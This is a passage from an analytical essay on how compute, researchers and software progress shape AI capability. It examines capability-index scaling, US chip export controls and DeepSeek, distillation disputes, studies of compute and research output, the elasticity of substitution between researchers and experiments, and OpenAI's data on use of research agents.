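Comparing slopes assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be the same increase in capability as a rise from 150 to 160. The distances on the ECI come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose to convert scores into capability.

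Progress on METR's time horizon can look explosive or steady depending on the unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. In minutes, that increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings.

Lewis suggests that a change in the benchmarks could explain the 2024 kink, since smoothly stretching the scale would not by itself produce a kink at one moment. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. If the index does not fully correct for this change, it will overstate the newer models' gains.

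METR's task set has a similar division. The easiest quarter consists mostly of short software actions. Most of the rest are longer tasks, and Lewis argues that these separate models more sharply. The trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start to succeed at the long ones. The breaks in the two series might therefore come from the same kind of flaw, and if so, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The straight line on WeirdML, a single benchmark, is also consistent with this explanation.

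Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The index may have corrected for the sharper tests properly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them scored near the floor or the ceiling. The most direct check would be to refit the index with an unchanged set of tests, which Lewis did not do.

Some of the evidence for a reasoning effect does not depend on how the index's scale is stretched, because stretching preserves the order of scores and therefore the time one group of models takes to match another. GPT-4.5 was the first model without reasoning training to match o1-mini's score, five and a half months after o1-mini's release, and it still scored well below the full o1. That lead could shrink if the index contained fewer tests of mathematics and code. Removing this dependence on the choice of tests would require refitting the index on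 benchmarks from before 2024, and recent models score close to the maximum on many of those.

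## Shocks to the supply of computing power

An outside event that changes only the supply of chips would give clearer evidence than release dates. To serve as an instrument for compute, the event would have to change some developers' compute by a measurable amount, for reasons unrelated to their prospects, without changing their research priorities or their use of other companies' models.

As of December 2026, no published study has used a valid instrument to estimate the effect of compute on model capability. The closest work on AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses local wages, which change the cost of researchers relative to chips, as an instrument to estimate how far companies substitute between the two. Its outcome is compute per researcher, measured in 27 observations, so it does not measure how good the resulting models were.

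US export controls on chips look like a better candidate, because they struck one country's developers and not another's.

### Which developers the chip controls affected

The United States has tightened its controls in stages since October 2022 and has also loosened them.

| Date | Change in US rules | What Chinese developers could still use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia's H800, a version of its best chip with slower links to other chips |
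| October 2023 | Limits extended to the H800 | Chips already bought, the much slower H20, and rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on the technology for making advanced chips | The same |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing framework, withdrawn in May 2025 before its main duties applied | The same |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Chips already bought, Chinese chips, and rented chips abroad |
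| By February 2026 | Decision to allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20 | H200s, subject to approval |
| November 2026 | New limits on chips for overseas data centres, and licences for sales to five more countries | H200s, Chinese chips, and chips already bought |

Some of these rules clearly affected trade. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H20 licence requirement led Nvidia to take a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. But the rules covered chips shipped to China, and a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The rules therefore barely affected a large company with foreign data centres, but had much more effect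 on a start-up that could not afford to rent abroad.

Smuggling blurs the boundary further. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have reached China. The controls can work as intended only if officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent compute or pooling weaker chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

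### How far Chinese compute fell

Export rules restrict new purchases but leave existing chips in place, so their effect builds up slowly. For example, a company might own 10,000 chips and plan to buy 10,000 more each year, but be limited to 2,000 by the rules. After one year it would have 12,000 chips instead of 20,000, a shortfall of 40%. After three years it would have 16,000 instead of 40,000, a shortfall of 60%. Companies that expect a ban also buy early, so their compute can rise just before the rule takes effect. An analyst who looked for a sudden drop in Chinese capability after October 2022 would therefore find none, even if compute mattered a great deal.

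Estimates of China's shortfall vary widely. *The economics of compute export controls*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that without chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could cut that ratio to 1.2. The essay also reports that Chinese-made chips supplied less than a tenth of China's AI compute in 2024 and should supply 30% to 40% in 2026.

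Actual policy has fallen between those extremes. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute in the short term. In November 2026, The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve those sales faster. That month, his department also issued the new limits on overseas data centres.

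This uncertainty makes any estimate of compute's effect uncertain too. If the controls lowered Chinese models' ECI scores by 6 points and halved their compute, a doubling of compute adds 6 points. If the controls cut compute to an eighth, a doubling adds only 2.

### The gap between Chinese and US models

Measuring the effect of US chip export controls requires comparing the current gap between Chinese and American models with the gap that would exist without the controls. In April 2026 testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier. That is not obviously different from the position in early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 scored 3 points above a model that OpenAI had released four months earlier, though below OpenAI's best.

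US developers are a poor guide to how Chinese developers would have fared without the export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and investment in American AI companies then rose sharply. Chan attributes the compute shortage at Chinese companies, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as to the controls. A difference-in-differences estimate would count the effects of both the American investment increase and Chinese companies' limited capital as effects of the controls. The controls also affected American developers, since chips that Nvidia could not sell in China were available to other buyers.

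Another problem is that the trend in the Chinese lag depends on the scale. At the ECI's growth rates, a steady seven-month lag equaled 4.8 points before the 2024 break and 9.0 after it. The Chinese position therefore worsened by more than 4 points over a period that includes several rounds of controls, even though the lag in months did not change.

### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, more than two years after the first US chip export controls. Both came close to the best American models using far less compute than people expected. Some conclude that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient, and others that it was never very short of chips.

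A shortage of advanced chips could plausibly have pushed DeepSeek to develop more efficient methods. The H800 matched the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's unrestricted H100, but its direct links to other chips were less than half as fast. Developers split a large model across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips waiting. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own software to schedule this traffic and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision. They also used a mixture-of-experts design, which saves arithmetic on every token. Jin and colleagues cite V3 and R1 as evidence of China's capacity to innovate under constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

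On the other reading, V3 and R1 are evidence about the effects of a year of slower links between chips, but provide little evidence about the tighter limits of October 2023. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before October 2022, and the H800 remained legal to export to China for another year. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's final training run used 2,048 H800s for a little under two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company could do that with chips bought legally in 2023, whatever happened to later shipments. The tighter limits would show up mainly in later models and in how many experiments DeepSeek could run.

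These readings can both be partly right, but neither explains why V3 would have needed special circumstances. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 6 times V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴, and GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold software progress a year would predict a 5.7-fold reduction in compute over that time. V3 also scored higher than GPT-4, so its real efficiency gain was larger than 6-fold, but the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 6-fold progress a year, would allow for a 23-fold reduction. V3 was very efficient for its date, but well within the range expected from software progress elsewhere.

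Companies with plenty of chips have also pursued efficiency. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though no export rule required it to. Slow links between chips probably shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering, but we cannot tell from one company's history whether DeepSeek would have built a better or worse V3 with unlimited H100s.

### Distillation and published methods

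Chinese and American developers also learn from one another, so neither group shows what would have happened without the other. DeepSeek built V3 on the transformer and on mixture-of-experts methods that Google researchers had published. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning training worked. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own recipe for it and R1's parameters, both of which American developers could then use. Jin and colleagues found that developers in the two countries adopted the main open models at similar rates just after release.

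Distillation transfers capability gains more directly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one openly published case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to companies short of compute because they could get repeated use from one expensive query.

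American companies say that others have done this covertly and on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. These exchanges are better compared with fine-tuning data than with the far larger 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's pre-training. Olmo 3 made most of its gain in mathematics while fine-tuning on about 2.25 million examples, a seventh as many. However, the 16 million exchanges were divided among several labs, and nobody outside those labs knows how many were used for training.

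On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy for developing models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

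China rejected the charge the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson, by contrast, called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chinese officials had made a similar defence at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

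Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The same official said that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a test, such as retraining a Chinese model without the American outputs. For R1, it is also disputed whether such distillation took place. DeepSeek's researchers have denied training it on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model learned from web text that may include AI-written material.

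If Chinese developers distil more because they are short of chips, distillation is one of the effects of the export controls. A comparison that includes it could still fairly estimate the controls' effect on Chinese capability, but it would understate the effect of compute.

### Export-control studies with a comparison group

A better comparison comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft list covered 77 product categories, and officials removed 18 of them after public comments and a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported products on the final list with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

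The controls reduced imports. Affected companies' imports of the listed products from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers did not fill the gap. Affected companies then raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents, but from a very low base, so the increase was only 0.07 patents per company a year.

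Officials did not choose the dropped products at random. They considered military usefulness, the volume of US exports and whether other countries sold the same goods, so the two sets of importers may have differed in ways that affect innovation. The two groups' patenting showed no sign of diverging before 2007, which is reassuring. When Liu and colleagues matched companies one to one on size, growth and past research, the effect on patents remained, but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant.

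The study supports the idea that scarcity spurs research, and shows why export controls make a poor instrument for compute. If a company responds to losing chips by doing more research, the controls change its algorithms as well as its compute. The extra research did not make up for the lost imports, at least in the years studied, as the affected companies' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. Patents on electrical machinery are also a very different outcome from the capability of a language model.

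Jin and colleagues studied AI development by counting forks on GitHub, which are copies of a software project that developers make in order to work on it. They compared activity in the weeks around four US policy dates: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After these dates, projects related to language models gained 0.143 forks per project each week in the series they associate with China, compared with 0.012 in the American series.

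They had no record of where each developer lived, so they assigned every fork made up to hour 17 of the day to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours include the whole European and Indian working day and the morning in New York. The estimate could therefore reflect growing interest in open models across most of the world. Other events also fall inside the windows. Twenty-four days after the December 2024 rules, DeepSeek released V3, and people would have copied its code even without the rules.

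In the same study, Chinese researchers' output of papers on saving compute grew relative to American output after 2022. The measure is a difference in the number of papers, so it would also rise if Chinese AI research were growing faster on every topic. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, which is all the design can support. Even without these limits, the study would measure what developers copy and write about, not how capable their models are.

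### Compute and research output

Studies of science in general have much better designs, but they measure papers and citations rather than capability. A frontier company can greatly improve its models without publishing anything, and a university group can publish many papers on models that are years behind.

The simplest approach is to compare papers that used more hardware with papers that used less. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Ten times the reported GPU capacity was associated with a citation ranking 3.52 percentage points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. The top fifth of papers by capacity had at least 84% of the hardware but only 27 to 32% of the citations. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Hao and colleagues,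 which found that GPU resources were associated with more publications and citations in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

Adding GPU capacity to the statistical model explained only 0.42% more of the variation in citations. As with compute and benchmark scores, a small share of the variance does not mean a small effect. The measure of GPU capacity is also crude, because it multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and ignores how long they ran. Only 38.5% of the papers reported enough to calculate it. The main problem is that groups with more chips tend to have more money and better-known authors. Controls for institution and team remove some of that difference, but the correlation still does not show what would happen if a given group received more chips.

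In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treated AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a shock to ten AI conferences. The victory surprised the field and showed that GPUs could train far better neural networks. They compared these conferences with other computer science conferences, using 171,394 papers from 2000 to 2019. Because the two groups did not clearly follow the same trend before 2012, they built a synthetic control for each AI conference. This is a weighted combination of unaffected conferences that tracks the AI conference before the shock and estimates how it would have developed without it.

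Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this comparison predicts, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence partly to unequal access to compute. But AlexNet introduced a new method as well as demonstrating new hardware, and its success set off a rush of hiring and acquisitions, any of which could have favoured rich institutions. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that deep learning concentrated AI research, but much weaker evidence that compute was the reason.

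The spread of early computers comes closer to a shock to compute alone. Aldighieri and Malpassi, in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, traced 2,200 installations at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities often got their first machine years apart, depending on donations and grants. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, and the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958. A university that acquired a computer might also have been growing for other reasons, so Aldighieri and Malpassi compared subjects within each university. They compared the change after installation in subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation in the early 1940s with the change in other subjects, then subtracted the same difference at universities still waiting for a computer.

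Ten years after installation, output in the calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences was about 15% higher relative to other areas, and their papers received about 22% more citations. The gains were largest in subjects where scientists already knew which calculations they wanted but could not do them. How much extra compute helps therefore depends on whether a lack of compute is limiting researchers, which may differ greatly between a university today and a company with a hundred thousand chips.

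*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) has the design closest to a valid instrument. It studies XSEDE, a programme that gave American researchers time on supercomputers. A committee first judged how much computing each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Staff then used a formula to cut the recommended amounts to fit the supply. The formula used only the recommended amount and the share of the project's funding that came from the National Science Foundation. For two similar projects in the same field and year, the size of the cut depended on how many other people had applied.

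Across 711 projects, raising the share of recommended computing that a project received by 10 percentage points led to about 15% more papers. The average project received 90% of what the committee recommended, so raising it to 100% means 11% more computing. Output thus rose proportionally more than computing, which is surprising if returns diminish, although some projects may need a minimum amount of computing to produce anything. The sample excludes projects with no recorded papers, but this probably does not explain the result, because Boudou and McKeon found that whether a project entered the sample was unrelated to its share of computing.

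The extra papers also covered newer and less popular topics and received fewer citations. Whether researchers made more progress therefore depends on the measure, even with nearly ideal variation in compute. The most common fields were materials research, biophysics and materials engineering. A similar formula for allocating GPUs among groups that train language models would provide an instrument for capability if someone scored the models.

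## Researchers and experiment compute as causes of better algorithms

Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of changes to the training recipe and testing them on chips, so extra compute raises capability through experiments as well as through larger training runs. Most estimates of software progress count the gains from these experiments entirely as algorithmic progress.

### Compute for experiments and compute for the final run

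Experiment compute is all the compute used to develop models except the final training runs that produce released models. It includes tests of new methods and models that are never released. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for the Olmo 3 models.

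Suppose a company has 10²⁶ FLOP a year and uses 10²⁵ for its final training run and the rest for experiments. If it lost half its chips but kept the final run the same size, its experiment compute would fall 56%, from 9 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regression on training compute would show no change in compute. If the company's algorithms then improved more slowly, the regression would attribute the slowdown to algorithms, although the chip shortage caused it.

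If researchers had less compute for experiments, how much algorithmic progress slowed would depend on whether they could compensate by thinking harder, choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

### How easily researchers can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute can replace researchers. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises 6-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, doubles with an elasticity of 1 and stays the same with an elasticity of 0.

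The elasticity also determines what happens when only one input grows. The usual formula, with researchers L and compute K equally important, is:

research effort = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table sets K to 1 and starts from L = 1, which gives a research effort of 1.

| Elasticity | 2× the researchers | 10× the researchers | 100× the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |
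| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, the two are complements and research effort has a ceiling, which is 2 when the elasticity is 0.5. If it is above 1, they are substitutes and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. Forecasts of a software-driven acceleration depend heavily on this elasticity, because AI systems could increase the supply of research labour much faster than anyone can build chips.

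Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity if companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. The regression includes firm fixed effects, like the developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression.

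This version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced the second input with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its final training runs. They did this because researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the models they plan to release, and those models keep growing. In the regression, this change means adding training compute as a control. The elasticity falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and near-frontier experiments look like almost perfect complements.

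| Sample or method | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The same data support both answers because, relative to wages, a FLOP became much cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier runs grew so fast. Companies bought far more FLOPs per employee, as they would if chips could replace people. But they did not respond to the higher price of experiments by hiring many more people for each one, which they would have done if people could replace experiments.

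The data are not enough to choose between the two versions, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using You's ratio of 9 to 1 everywhere would give the same elasticities, because a constant multiplier does not affect the slope. But assuming a constant ratio matters a great deal, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

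The assumption also changes what the second regression measures. If research compute is always a third of training compute, only headcount can vary on the left-hand side once the regression controls for training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that when a company's wages rose 1% relative to compute prices, its headcount rose by about 0.1% at a given amount of training compute. This describes hiring at four fast-growing companies and is weak evidence about how research works. The regression explains 98% of the variation largely because training compute appears on both sides.

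The first estimate has a different weakness. Companies bought more compute after 2020 partly because scaling laws had shown that larger models were better, and investors funded them. Suppose wages doubled relative to compute prices and compute per employee rose 6-fold, but 3-fold of this came from the new enthusiasm for scale. The response to prices was then only 2-fold, and the true elasticity is 1 instead of 2.58. The estimate does fall to 1.49 in the data from 2020 onwards. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the table implies complements rather than substitutes, and neither it nor the 1.49 differs significantly from 1.

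Whitfill and Wu concede that wages and compute per employee may have a common cause. If researchers become more productive, companies will raise their pay and give them more chips, even if neither input can replace the other. To address this, they use local wages as an instrument, assuming that pay in a city affects a company's mix of people and chips only through the cost of its staff. The results barely change. However, the AI boom that led companies to buy chips probably also raised pay in San Francisco, which would violate this assumption. In the experiments version, the instrument is also slightly too weak by the usual rule of thumb. Whitfill and Wu were still looking for better instruments when they published, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later paper they both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

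### The compute behind 36 innovations

The two versions differ on whether useful experiments have to grow as fast as frontier models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on this. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to add up the operations in all its experiments, where the paper gave enough detail, and to work out the speed of the hardware.

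| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

The transformer's inventors did all their published experiments on one machine with eight chips. A machine with eight Nvidia H100s, running at a third of its top speed, could now repeat them in about four hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of the nine still needed many chips, because a method for coordinating many chips has to be tested on many chips.

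Among the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute became only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so researchers were spending more. Over a similar period, the largest training runs grew about 5-fold a year, which means published experiments roughly halved in size each year relative to the frontier. This growth rate falls between the cases that the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model suit, which are experiments of a fixed size and experiments that keep pace with the frontier.

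Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a hardware limit equivalent to eight H100s would have ruled out about half of them. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

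The count treats every innovation as equally valuable, but in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the transformer was worth far more than any later refinement, and it fits well under both caps. The cap on chips would have excluded ZeRO, but a developer limited to eight chips would have had little use for it. Both points suggest that the surviving half of the innovations provided more than half of the value to a developer under a cap. Barnett also notes that the researchers used all the compute they had, and might have managed with less if they had to.

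Other omissions make the caps look weaker than they would be. The largest is failed ideas. If a company tests 100 ideas at 10²⁰ FLOP each and five work, it uses 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per success, but the five papers would report 10²⁰ each. If a developer's experiments used nine times the compute of V3's final run, they would total about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 15,000 times GPT-2's training compute. The published compute figures in Barnett's list account for only a small part of that total, and the rest presumably goes to failures, repeated tests at larger sizes and post-training, which the list leaves out.

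The list also leaves out secret methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run the largest experiments and publish few of the results. Their discoveries may need more compute than those that reached open models.

Gains that appear only at scale are harder to judge. For example, a team under the GPT-2 cap would have had trouble noticing the benefit of rebalancing parameters and data, because most of it appears in larger runs. But some gains that grow with scale can be detected in small runs. Researchers can train models of several small sizes and extend the trend, as OpenAI did when it predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. The transformer was already better than the LSTM in very small models. The usefulness of small runs depends on how often their trends hold at the frontier, and we can't estimate this from a list of successes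 because it omits the ideas that stopped working at scale.

The compute needed for innovations is also growing. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation that needed a significant number of operations would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A compute cap that would have excluded half of past innovations would then exclude many more of the new ones.

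### AI agents as research labour

Whitfill and Wu could treat researchers and chips as separate inputs because they assumed that AI did no research work before 2025. A company can now get research labour by running AI agents on its own chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of coding agents a day in mid-August, at public prices. By October, the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news report on a second set of figures from November. This fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, although running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than its public prices. The heaviest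 users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Between March and October, agents also completed more of their tasks without help. The share rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Better models explain only an unknown part of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they handed over. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only these two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 60% would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

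OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how they value the agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that would accept this trade believes that agents make each remaining member at least 1.67 times as productive (1 / 0.6). The question was hypothetical and concerned how well agents replace colleagues, so the answers do not show whether agents or colleagues can replace experiments.

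OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November report, separates inputs such as agent use from outputs, which include code, experiments and OpenAI's version of the ECI. Only the ECI measures better models, and it also rises with training compute. The number of experiments is the most useful output for judging whether labour or chips limit research. The September post reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but noted that OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum user reads the November charts as showing that experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising while agent use grew tenfold from July.

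If that reading is right, it is consistent with labour and experiment compute being complements, since extra labour cannot produce more experiments when the chips are already busy. But the same pattern would appear if researchers ran larger experiments, or used agents mainly to write code and analyse results. Code can be useful without leading to an experiment, and a count of experiments does not measure how much researchers learn from each one. Interviews gave more direct, though anecdotal, evidence of where algorithms come from. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

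In August, after early evidence that the Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure systems. Within a week, the compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that other models had been using about three times as much compute as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2% as researchers found other uses for the chips. This was one week at one company, and the figures do not show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable. But they do show that restricting one model is a poor instrument for total experiment compute, because the total hardly changes.

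### Assigning researchers and compute at random

Company records cannot separate the effects of researchers and experiment compute, because managers give more of both to the teams they expect to succeed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies randomly assign some teams extra researchers, some extra experiment compute, some both and some neither. If doubling a team's researchers or its compute alone did not speed up its progress, but doubling both made it progress twice as fast, the two inputs would be nearly perfect complements.

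Doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2.58, so no realistic experiment of that size could distinguish the two values. A tenfold increase would clearly distinguish them, but hiring ten times as many people for randomly chosen teams would be extremely expensive.

The paper's first cheaper substitute, using AI labour instead of human labour, would help with this. A company could give each team a randomly chosen budget for agents, from a tenth to ten times the usual amount, and vary its experiment compute separately. OpenAI already records agent use by researcher. This design would measure how well agents replace experiments. That may differ from how well people do, since agents are much better at monitoring runs than at judging which ideas are worth testing. Agents also run on chips, so the company would need to count their compute separately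 from experiment compute. The paper reports no known data on how AI companies divide their spending between agents and experiments.

A survey of managers would be even cheaper, costing almost nothing. The company would ask how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The answers would be guesses, and most managers have never seen their compute double while everything else stayed the same. The questions would also need to state whether the company's next model will be larger, because Whitfill and Wu's two versions give different results in that case.

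Even the full experiment would face two difficulties. Teams in one company share code and results, so a discovery by a team with extra resources would also help the others, and the experiment would understate the effect of those resources. The gains are also very uneven, with two changes supplying most of the total in Gundlach and colleagues' account. A trial with a few dozen teams over several months would mostly measure small improvements of about 1.2-fold, and a single discovery as important as the transformer could completely change its average.

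## What the findings imply for forecasts and for limits on compute

No AI company has published a trial like this, so forecasters and governments have to rely on weaker evidence. Many of their questions depend on whether software would keep improving if compute grew more slowly.

### When compute growth slows

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow perhaps 3.5-fold a year, down from 4.5-fold. He expected growth to slow further by around 2029 as investment or chip factories reached their limits. He roughly estimated that AI chips already took up 15% of factory capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry needs new factories.

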